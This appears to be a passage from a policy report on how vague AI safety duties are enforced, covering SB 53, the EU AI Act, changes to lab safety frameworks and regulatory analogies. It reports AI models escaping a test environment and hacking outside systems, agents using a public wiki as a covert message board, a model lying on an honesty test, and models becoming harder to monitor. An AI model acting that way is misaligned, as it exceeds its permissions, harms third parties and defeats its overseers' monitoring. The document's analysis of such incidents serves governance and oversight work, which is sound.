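The second set of complaints is easier to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which committed it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports for three later releases (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older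 Preparedness Framework, but that document has no category for loss of control. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that the law leaves it "totally up to [developers] to choose what the rules are."

Precise promises are easier to enforce, which gives developers a reason not to make them. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's framework of August 2025 made the unusually precise promise not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a programming model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force. A company that made the same promise today would risk a penalty, so its lawyers would probably advise it to leave out the number.

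Developers have also begun to separate what they promise the public from what they promise the state. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements, and left practices that go beyond them in its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) likewise leaves SB 53's requirements to separate documents. There are innocent reasons for this, since laws define "catastrophic risk" differently and a company may want one policy for all countries. But the separation probably means California can't penalise a company merely for failing to follow the more ambitious document. The ban on misleading statements would still apply if the company falsely claimed to have followed that document.

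SB 53 also failed to cover an incident of the kind it was meant to bring to light, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. One of the late amendments had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. If the risk of critical harm was serious enough, a duty of reasonable care would at least have let a court consider whether the test environment was secure enough, whatever OpenAI had promised.

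### How three frameworks changed

If developers take less care when the law allows it, successive versions of their frameworks should show it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The table classifies the main changes since then by whether each demands more of the developer, less, or something different. One row is a change in practice that OpenAI has said it will add to its framework.

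| Developer and date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Regular tests after six months of improvements to a model instead of three | Loosened |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests should match the efforts of likely attackers, instead of using 1% of compute and a sixfold safety buffer | Reworded |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Covers models that might deceive their developers | Tightened |
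| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Loosened |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Can release a "high" capability model with sufficient safeguards; before, remaining risk had to be "medium" or lower | Reworded |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk | Loosened |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Can reduce safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Loosened |
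| OpenAI, April 2025 | Covers misaligned models that it uses internally | Tightened |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation | Tightened |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No longer promises to pause, whatever rivals do, if its safeguards are inadequate | Loosened |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Tightened |
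| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Tracks some risks earlier and protects weights better against insiders and well-funded groups | Tightened |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Narrows its definition of AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | Reworded |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools | Tightened |

Six changes loosened a commitment and six tightened one, but the count is not very informative because some changes matter far more than others. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising an unconditional pause outweighs several of the rest.

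Some of the loosening has a good technical explanation. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because nobody could measure one reliably, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it found that the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The second change also shows how a company can respond to its own breach. In an October 2024 update on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported the longer interval and admitted that its latest tests had been three days late. A regulator with a three-month rule might also have concluded that a longer interval would allow better tests, but it would have had less reason to want the extra time.

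The change on insiders is harder to assess. Anthropic removed insiders from the security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied that standard to a released model, Claude Opus 4. It reasoned that the main danger came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. That may be right, but the timing made it look as if Anthropic couldn't meet the requirement, and outsiders had no way to tell whether it could. In April 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind added protection against insiders in its new security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. If a regulator had measured "adequate" security by what leading developers promised, its answer on insiders would have depended on the year and the company.

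OpenAI's first release rule, in OpenAI (2023), barred release of any model whose risk was above "medium" after safeguards. In the second version, "high" describes what a model can do before safeguards, and OpenAI may release such a model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The change is therefore smaller than it looks in Fortune (2025), which contrasted the new willingness to release "high risk" models with the earlier promise to release nothing above "medium". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, called the new structure more sensible but objected that the document "isn’t much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't said how sure it had to be that safeguards worked.

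### Safeguards that depend on rivals

By February 2026, all three companies had stated in their frameworks that their safeguards could depend on what other developers did, which is the circularity that critics feared vague laws would create.

The most detailed version is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (April 2025). If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, conclude that lowering its safeguards would not increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

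These conditions are stricter than the usual summary, which is that OpenAI will drop its safeguards if a competitor does. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them. In the example of the five filters, a developer at 99 could cite the one at 90 and drop to 91. If the weakest developer later fell to 80, the others could argue for 81. Only the judgement about overall risk would prevent this, and a company could honestly conclude that its own filter made little difference once a dangerous model was freely available. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause.

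Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable in absolute terms. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because if it paused by itself, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, so the change was less sudden than it seemed.

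A single company can reasonably decide not to pause alone, because a lone pause may achieve little and make the most careful developer lose its influence. But when every developer reasons this way, the least careful one determines how much care the others take. This is a good argument for a law that sets a minimum level of care over one that asks each developer to keep its own promises.

But Anthropic's new policy also contains commitments to greater care. If the company has a clear lead with a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay further work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If its competitors all have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures. Both commitments depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

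During 2026, the level of care mostly rose. After its models escaped in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted California's rules to require more than reporting. A company that already pays for expensive safeguards has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for them too, so its interest and the public's may coincide here.

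Anthropic also tightened its practice. Its July rewording made the threshold for AI-driven research harder to cross, but on 10 November the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on the models and progress it expected, and that a day earlier it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

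Companies have raised the level of care as well as lowered it, so the evidence doesn't show a simple decline. But they made these changes for their own reasons and could reverse any of them, which should still worry a regulator. No legislature required Anthropic's pause, and none could object if Anthropic ended it next week.

The treatment of manipulation risk is the clearest sign that outside rules can stop a decline in care. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would handle persuasion through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used its models. Three months later, the EU's Code made it compulsory to cover harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to show that the company met the Code, includes this risk. If the Midas Project is right, however, OpenAI has yet to publish a risk tier for it.

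### Judging a whole industry

American courts dealt with a version of this problem in a case about two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*. In March 1928, they were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radios, and their owner pointed out that hardly any tug company supplied them.

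In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is normally reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what is required. On this view, a developer can't defend a weak filter by showing that its four competitors' filters are also weak.

Hand's case was easier to decide than an AI case might be. Radios were cheap and reliable, and the trial judge had found that most tugs on the coast carried one, usually because a crew member had bought it. Hand could therefore see exactly what the owners had failed to do. A modern court could judge a developer's failure to isolate a test environment in the same way, because software engineers have long known how to cut a computer off from the internet. It would have much more trouble deciding that developers should have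 used a better method of aligning their models, because no such method was on sale and the people best able to describe one worked for the defendants.

Courts have also deferred more to experts than to tug owners. American judges traditionally let doctors' usual practice determine what care they owed patients, because the judges doubted their own ability to assess medicine. AI developers could ask for the same deference, and they might get it because there are so few independent experts.

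Hand's ruling also gives little help under SB 53, which holds a developer only to its own framework. A court can't declare a published promise too weak if the statute doesn't require a stronger one. Negligence law still applies, but a plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness harmed them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General raise the question of carelessness before anyone was hurt, if a violation created an imminent threat to public safety.

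Another approach in European law is to read "state of the art" as what developers could achieve, not what they usually do. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explained the difference in its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor. An official applying generally recognised technical rules only has to find out what most practitioners accept, but one applying the state of the art has to look at the forefront of technical development and take a side when engineers disagree. Germany's nuclear law went further and required precautions in line with the latest science, even if nobody could yet build them.

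Suppose OpenAI's monitoring works well and no other developer has anything like it. If "appropriate" means usual, the others don't have to consider it until most of them have adopted it. If it means achievable, they may have had to consider it from August 2026, when OpenAI described the system and its cost. The second reading makes it much harder for the industry to lag together, but it has the awkward side effect that a developer raises its own legal duty, as well as its competitors', by publishing a good but expensive safeguard, and can avoid this by keeping quiet.

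The definition in the EU's Code is closer to the German state of the art than to usual practice. To apply it against a developer, the AI Office has to know what researchers can do and be willing to say that a leading company has fallen behind. If the office waits for the industry to agree, it will end up applying usual practice instead of the Code's definition.

Published changelogs, unlike Hand's rule or the German reading, can do some good without an independent judge. Most of the Anthropic changes in the table, including some unflattering ones, come from the company's own changelog. Employees, customers, journalists and competitors can use such a list to embarrass a company. But the company chooses how to describe its changes. Anthropic called its April 2026 revisions "mostly clarificatory" while acknowledging that some were substantive, and its changelog has only two sentences and a link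 for the far larger February rewrite. A reader has to compare the documents to find the promise that was removed, and exposing the removal only works if the company minds the exposure.

Anthropic warns in its own policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another’s", and recommends that third parties, rather than developers, decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. New York has taken a small step towards that. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. Depending on the scope of that power, the office could require more than companies have voluntarily promised.

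## How open-textured duties have aged in workplace safety, nursing homes, pollution control and finance

New York's new office and the EU's AI Office have few past AI decisions to guide them in interpreting words such as "appropriate". Regulators in older fields have worked with similar words for decades, but few researchers have studied how well they have worked. A UK government research paper on goals-based and rules-based regulation found little systematic comparison of the two, and noted that almost every real regime mixes them. The best-known cases tend to be striking successes or failures, so they are a poor guide to how such duties usually fare, but are more useful for working out why some succeed and others fail.

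### A coal mine roof

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to protect its employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament took the phrase from older statutes, and lawyers still interpret it through a 1949 case about a coal mine.

A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that an owner that failed could escape liability only by proving that securing the road was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board, which ran the mine, argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*.

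In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must make a "computation", weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. The Board had not shown this, and Edwards's widow won.

Asquith gave no figures, so suppose a roof has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing someone, and miners will use the road for 20 years. Without supports, the expected number of deaths is 0.02. A post on a forum for safety professionals, *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, puts the official value of preventing a death at just over £2m, so removing this risk is worth about £40,000. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would not justify spending more. Under the gross-disproportion test, the owner may have to spend several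 times as much. According to the post, official guidance suggests a limit of about ten times, or £400,000 here. Under that limit, the owner would have to install supports costing £100,000 but not supports costing £1m.

The factor of ten is not law, and the same post mentions another judgment that would make so high a factor unlikely. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* notes that the safety regulator relies on Edwards even though it was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and is older than the 1974 Act. So lawyers still disagree about how much the phrase requires, more than 75 years after Edwards defined it.

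The European Commission thought the phrase was too lenient. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, records that the Commission took the UK to the European Court of Justice in March 2005 because the EU's 1989 directive on workplace safety contains no such qualification. The Court rejected the challenge in June 2007. According to Inner Temple Library's *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2007), it held that the directive did not make employers liable when they were not at fault, so the Commission had not proved its case.

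Before the judgment, ETUI-REHS, a trade-union research institute, had attacked the British wording in *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*. It cited the deaths of two road workers who moved a 9.1-metre lighting tower under power cables 7.5 metres high. Their employer said it could not have foreseen what the men did, and in 2006 the Court of Appeal allowed it to use that argument in its defence. AI developers could make the same argument, often honestly, about many harms.

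The meaning of the phrase can also lag behind the evidence. A 1972 government code set the limit for noise at work at 90 decibels, but knitting workers exposed to slightly less lost some of their hearing. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that an average employer could rely on the code until the end of the 1980s. Two large companies that had understood the danger sooner were liable from 1985. For well over a decade, an official number had defined what a general duty required of most employers.

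British employers that cannot practicably prevent exposure to a hazardous substance must also control it "adequately", which is a stricter duty than it sounds. The regulations, which the court quotes in *Whitehead v Trustees of the Chatsworth Settlement*, define adequate control only by the nature of the substance and the exposure, so cost is irrelevant. The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity but does not say whether cost counts.

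In Britain, 651 employees died in workplace accidents in 1974. In 2024/25 the figure was 124, even though it now includes the self-employed. Much of the fall came from the closure of mines and heavy industry, and countries with different laws also became safer. A vague duty can therefore coexist with a large improvement in safety over 50 years, but these figures don't show that the wording caused it.

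### Thirty-one standards against five hundred rules

After a series of nursing-home scandals, Australia introduced 31 standards in 1987, negotiated by governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a "homelike environment". Critics dismissed the standards as "motherhood statements". The United States had more than 500 federal rules for nursing homes by 1986, and many states added their own. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) report that they had expected American inspectors to be more consistent, but found that the Australian inspectors were.

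The project sent an experienced nurse into about 50 Australian nursing homes during their official inspections. The official team usually had two or three people, and the nurse did not discuss the standards with them during the visit. The nurse and the team separately rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", then compared ratings. The American figures come from earlier studies in which two teams inspected the same homes.

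| Study | Who inspected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A nurse and the official team, during the same visit | Same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes; reliability of total scores 0.93, where 1 is perfect |
| Wisconsin, 1982 | State and federal teams in 20 homes, about a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| New York and Massachusetts, 1985 | Two teams in 13 homes at the same time | Both teams cited 58% of deficiencies |
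| Tennessee, 1987 | Two teams in 21 homes, a day apart | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched more than 100 inspections. American inspectors had far too many rules to check, so they tended to decide that something was wrong and then search for a rule to cite. One inspector said they used a tenth of the rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. Nursing homes learned to satisfy the detailed checks. If inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, staff wheeled in sleeping residents. Australian inspection teams discussed the evidence for all 31 standards and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers.

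The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the Australian study counted all matching ratings while the American studies counted only violations. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and each finds 20 violations, five of which are the same. The second team has confirmed only 25% of the first team's findings, as in Tennessee. But the teams disagree on just 30 rules, so by the Australian measure they agree on 94%. The difference in measures does not fully explain the Australian result, since homes often failed the Australian standards and the raters agreed on failures about as often as on passes. But it does make it impossible to say how large the gap was.

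Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their conclusion "may simply not be true", because all the studies were small and flawed. They compared Australian inspectors only within a state, and suspected that inspectors from different states agreed less. Ratings can also be consistent but wrong. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that initial Australian visits consistently missed.

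The 31 standards lasted about ten years. In 1997 Australia replaced them with an accreditation scheme that had 44 "expected outcomes", most of them also broadly worded. Broad wording was not enough to keep inspectors looking at how residents lived. A state-run home at Oakden in South Australia passed all 44 outcomes in 2016, and the state government decided to close it the following year after an investigation found neglect and abuse.

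### Best available techniques

Britain began regulating chemical pollution in 1863, when the Alkali Act required alkali works to capture 95% of their hydrochloric acid gas. Most works soon captured more than that, but the industry grew and the air stayed foul. In 1874 Parliament added a new numerical limit and a duty to use the "best practicable means" of controlling harmful gases.

EU law uses a similar combination. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 bases permits for large factories and power stations on the "best available techniques". "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if companies have developed it enough for the industry to use it at a viable cost, even if most plants haven't adopted it. This is close to the German courts' reading of "state of the art".

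An EU office in Seville defines the phrase for one industry at a time. Governments, companies and environmental groups send it data on what well-run plants emit, and it writes a reference document. After the member states vote, the Commission adopts the document's main conclusions, which include a range of emissions for each important pollutant. National authorities normally have to set limits that keep a plant within the range. They can allow higher emissions if the plant's location or technical features would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit.

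The general duty can therefore become stricter without an amendment to the directive. The directive's own limit for nitrogen oxides from large coal plants was 200 milligrams per cubic metre. In 2017 the conclusions for power stations generally reduced the yearly average for existing plants to 150 at most, and set the first EU-wide limits on mercury from coal plants.

But the process is slow:

| Step for large power stations | Date |
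|---|---|
| First reference document | 2006 |
| Work on the revision begins | October 2011 |
| Commission adopts the new conclusions | July 2017 |
| Existing plants must comply | August 2021 |

The revision took almost six years, and existing plants had another four years to comply. In January 2021 an EU court annulled the conclusions because the Commission had used the wrong voting rules, but left them in force while the Commission readopted them. Makers of bulk organic chemicals waited almost 15 years, from 2003 to 2017, for their first document to be replaced. The directive's target is no more than eight years between versions. If AI followed the power-station timetable, a revision that began when GPT-3 came out in 2020 would bind existing developers in 2030.

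National authorities also tended to choose the most lenient figure in each range. Amendments in 2024 required them to set the strictest limit a plant can achieve, and the EU opened a centre to look for promising new techniques. Emissions from large plants have fallen steeply, but fixed limits and the closure of coal plants also contributed.

### Northern Rock

Before the financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the most prominent advocate of principle-based regulation. It had 11 general principles, including one that required firms to maintain "adequate financial resources", and several thousand pages of more detailed rules. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) records that the FSA expected general principles to cope better with rapidly changing markets, and that politicians used them to attract business from New York to London.

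Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, had grown quickly by borrowing on financial markets instead of relying mainly on savers' deposits. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace that borrowing. In September its customers queued to withdraw their money, in the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The parliamentary Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* put most of the blame on the bank's directors but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

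The FSA's own auditors found that it had barely supervised the bank. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, lists the details:

- Supervisors held eight meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007, with none in 2005. Five of the eight took place on one day, and two were by telephone.
- The five largest retail banks had an average of 43 meetings in the same part of 2007, when Northern Rock had seven.
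- Until February 2007, Northern Rock's supervisors worked mainly on insurance companies.
- The panels that assessed its risks did not have to receive any developed financial analysis, so they could not see how unusual its funding was.

About 18 months before the run, one of those panels extended the gap between the bank's major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA maintained that even acceptable supervision might not have saved the bank.

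Black blames the FSA's supervision of large banks more than its principles. The FSA assumed that markets would correct themselves and that managers were the best judges of their own risks, so it checked whether a bank had the right committees and procedures but did not question its business strategy. Politicians pressed it to supervise even more lightly. The FSA's *Principles for Businesses* also said that, where firms took deposits, the FSA would not expect to use its powers over a breach of principle unless the breach was serious or persistent and had wider implications, such as for confidence in the financial system.

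Black suggests that the FSA's supervision of banks was not principle-based enough. Black's best evidence is that the FSA was strict with companies selling to the public. Under the single principle that firms must treat customers fairly, it made these companies prove that they were achieving six outcomes and send mystery shoppers to check their own sales staff. Strictness was much easier politically with retail firms because they could not easily move abroad and their customers were voters.

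Detailed risk calculations did no better. In June 2007 the FSA allowed Northern Rock to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. The bank concluded that it had capital to spare and raised its dividend by 30%, less than two months before it ran into trouble. The calculations largely left out its main weakness, which was how it borrowed.

After the crisis the FSA kept its principles but enforced them differently. It hired 30% more supervisory staff and began to question banks' judgements. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for senior posts at financial firms and rejected 25. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Parliament abolished the FSA in 2013, but Bank of England rules still require "adequate financial resources". CMS's *The new 'Principles for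 Businesses'* traces that rule to the FSA's principle.

### Houses that rotted

New Zealand replaced detailed local building rules in the early 1990s with a national code that stated the results a building must achieve. Roofs and outside walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. A builder could follow an officially approved method or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another method would work as well.

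Many builders then fixed flat cladding directly to frames of untreated pine, often on houses with little or no roof overhang. Water that got in could not drain or dry, and the frames rotted behind walls that looked sound. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that the accountants PriceWaterhouseCoopers put the cost at NZ$11.3bn. Higher estimates reach NZ$33bn, assuming that 110,000 homes would each cost NZ$300,000 to repair or replace.

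The term "undue dampness" was clear enough, since a house with a rotten frame plainly fails the test, but it was hard to predict which designs would fail. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the affair in 2003, blamed the new system for giving builders freedom without holding anyone properly accountable for the results. Councils and certifiers approved houses before they had been through a winter, and many of the building companies had closed by the time owners found the rot.

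Insurance and lawsuits failed to make bad builders pay because the main causes of the leaks could not be identified and priced, according to Regulatory Toolkit's *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*. It also describes weak "feedback loops" between the many local authorities that applied the code, so if a council in Auckland discovered that a type of wall leaked, other councils might go on approving it.

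Earlier reviews blamed performance-based law itself, but Zuccollo and Hensen dispute this. One reason to doubt the reviews is that a detailed technical standard, not the law's general wording, had allowed builders to use untreated pine. After the scandal, the government kept the performance-based code but replaced the national building authority and again required treated timber in most outside walls. For riskier designs, the approved method now included a drainage gap behind the cladding.

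*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* argues that New Zealand changed its law without developing the institutions to go with it. Those institutions would have had to collect technical knowledge and decide whether to allow new products whose performance nobody could measure in advance. Older institutions had avoided the problem by being conservative, which also kept out useful inventions.

### What separated the successes from the failures

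Britain and New Zealand kept the general wording after their disasters, which suggests that the wording was not the main problem. The cases differed most in how quickly regulators learned that they had accepted too little, and in whether anyone had the power and the will to overrule the company.

| Field | When a bad judgement shows | Similar cases to learn from | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
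| Workplace safety | Soon for accidents, decades later for deafness | Thousands a year | Inspectors and courts |
| Nursing homes | Often at the next visit | Every home | Inspectors, who can ask residents |
| Industrial pollution | As soon as someone measures emissions | Many similar plants | Permit authorities |
| Banking before 2007 | In a crisis, after years of apparent success | Few large banks | Supervisors who relied on managers |
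| New Zealand housing | Often years after approval | Thousands of houses, but little shared information | Mostly councils and certifiers, before anyone moved in |
| Frontier AI | At once for some failures, perhaps only in a catastrophe for others | A handful of developers | Mostly the developers |

For some duties, frontier AI is fairly similar to workplace safety. People try to get around models' safeguards every day, so a developer soon learns whether a filter works. Thefts of weights and escapes from test environments are rarer, but security engineers have decades of experience with similar problems. A regulator could collect such cases and make "adequate" more specific over time, as British courts and inspectors did in workplace safety.

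Large-scale biological attacks and loss of control over a model are much more like rot behind a wall or a bank that depends on markets staying open. Years without a disaster could mean that the safeguards are good, or that nobody has seriously tested them yet. Northern Rock looked successful until August 2007, and the FSA had responded to that apparent success by reviewing it less often. An AI regulator that relaxed its demands after several uneventful releases would make the same mistake.

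The Edwards test is much harder to apply when harm is rare and without precedent. Suppose experts put the chance that a model helps to cause an attack killing 10,000 people at somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected number of deaths is then between 1 and 100. If preventing each death is valued at £2m, a safeguard that removes the whole risk is worth between £2m and £200m. A safeguard costing £300m would cost 150 times the benefit on the low estimate, which is grossly disproportionate, but only 1.5 times the benefit on the high estimate, so the developer would have to install it. A mine owner can narrow such a range by looking at past roof falls, but an AI developer has no comparable record.

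In a case like this, the result depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. In the case brought by Edwards's widow, the Board had to show that supports were not worth the money. A developer with the same burden must install the safeguard if it can't rule out the high estimate. If the regulator instead has to prove that the safeguard is worthwhile, the regulator will probably lose. Putting the burden on developers seems right for the most severe harms, but it needs some limit, because otherwise anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could justify almost any expense.

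An AI regulator could borrow the idea of best available techniques and compare safeguards with what the best developers can achieve, instead of calculating the value of the harm. That works for anything a regulator can measure, such as how many attempts at misuse a filter stops. It works less well where no developer has a good solution, because the best available technique may still be unsafe. The regulator would also need to revise its comparisons within months, and probably couldn't wait for governments, companies and campaigners to agree on each figure.

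Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad duties under close oversight, but the failure of Northern Rock shows how easily that oversight can lapse. The FSA had an official policy of "close and continuous" supervision, and Black found that many in the organisation wrongly assumed it was happening. Governments that see AI companies as national champions may press regulators for a light touch, as British politicians did with banks. Black also argues that principle-based regulation depends on trust between firms and regulators. If AI developers' incentives differ from the public's as much as Schuett and colleagues assume, this approach is risky unless the regulator can check results for itself.

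Regulators could partly make up for the lack of disasters by learning from near misses. Building experts in New Zealand were reporting leaks by the late 1990s, several years before the government acted, and a national record of those reports would have shown that the same kinds of wall kept failing. Frontier AI already produces such warnings, but a regulator can't rely on being told about them, since California's law did not cover the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026.

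## Who decides whether a safeguard was sufficient, and how long it takes

An open-textured duty becomes stricter in practice only when someone with the authority to enforce it decides that a safeguard was not good enough. Until then, each developer relies on its own lawyers' reading of "appropriate", and the most lenient reading is usually the cheapest to follow. In the EU, the European Commission decides first, through its AI Office, and the Court of Justice can make the final ruling.

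### From a question to a fine

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the main powers by article. The table adds the later steps and the Commission's publicly known actions up to 6 December.

| Step | What it involves | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The developer must supply documents and answers | Several rounds since August |
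| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission or its experts test the model | None announced |
| Order (Article 93) | The developer must add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Proceedings and preliminary findings | The Commission states its case and the developer replies | None; press reports expect the first soon |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | None |
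| Court review | The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, under a paragraph that Mishcon de Reya reproduces | None |

The cap on fines is €15m for companies with a turnover below €500m and higher for larger ones. To fine a developer under *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a developer for breaking the Act, for withholding information or giving misleading answers, for ignoring an order, or for refusing access to a model. Only the first ground normally requires the Commission to judge whether a safeguard was good enough.

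Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a developer has at least 21 days to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file. These steps could take only a few weeks, so most of the delay in a real case would come from collecting evidence and agreeing on what it shows. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. It could therefore still be deciding in 2036 whether a safeguard from 2026 was state of the art at the time.

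The Commission can act faster in an emergency. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. But it would have to decide with less information about the model than it would have later.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies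 about copyright.

In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but, Cornelißen notes, would not say when it received it. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident as promptly as the Act requires. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though apparently not as a formal evaluation under Article 92. The next day a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall models in extreme cases.

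The most important requests concern two incidents from the summer. In July, OpenAI's models escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other incident, an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

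The European Commission says in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that it asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

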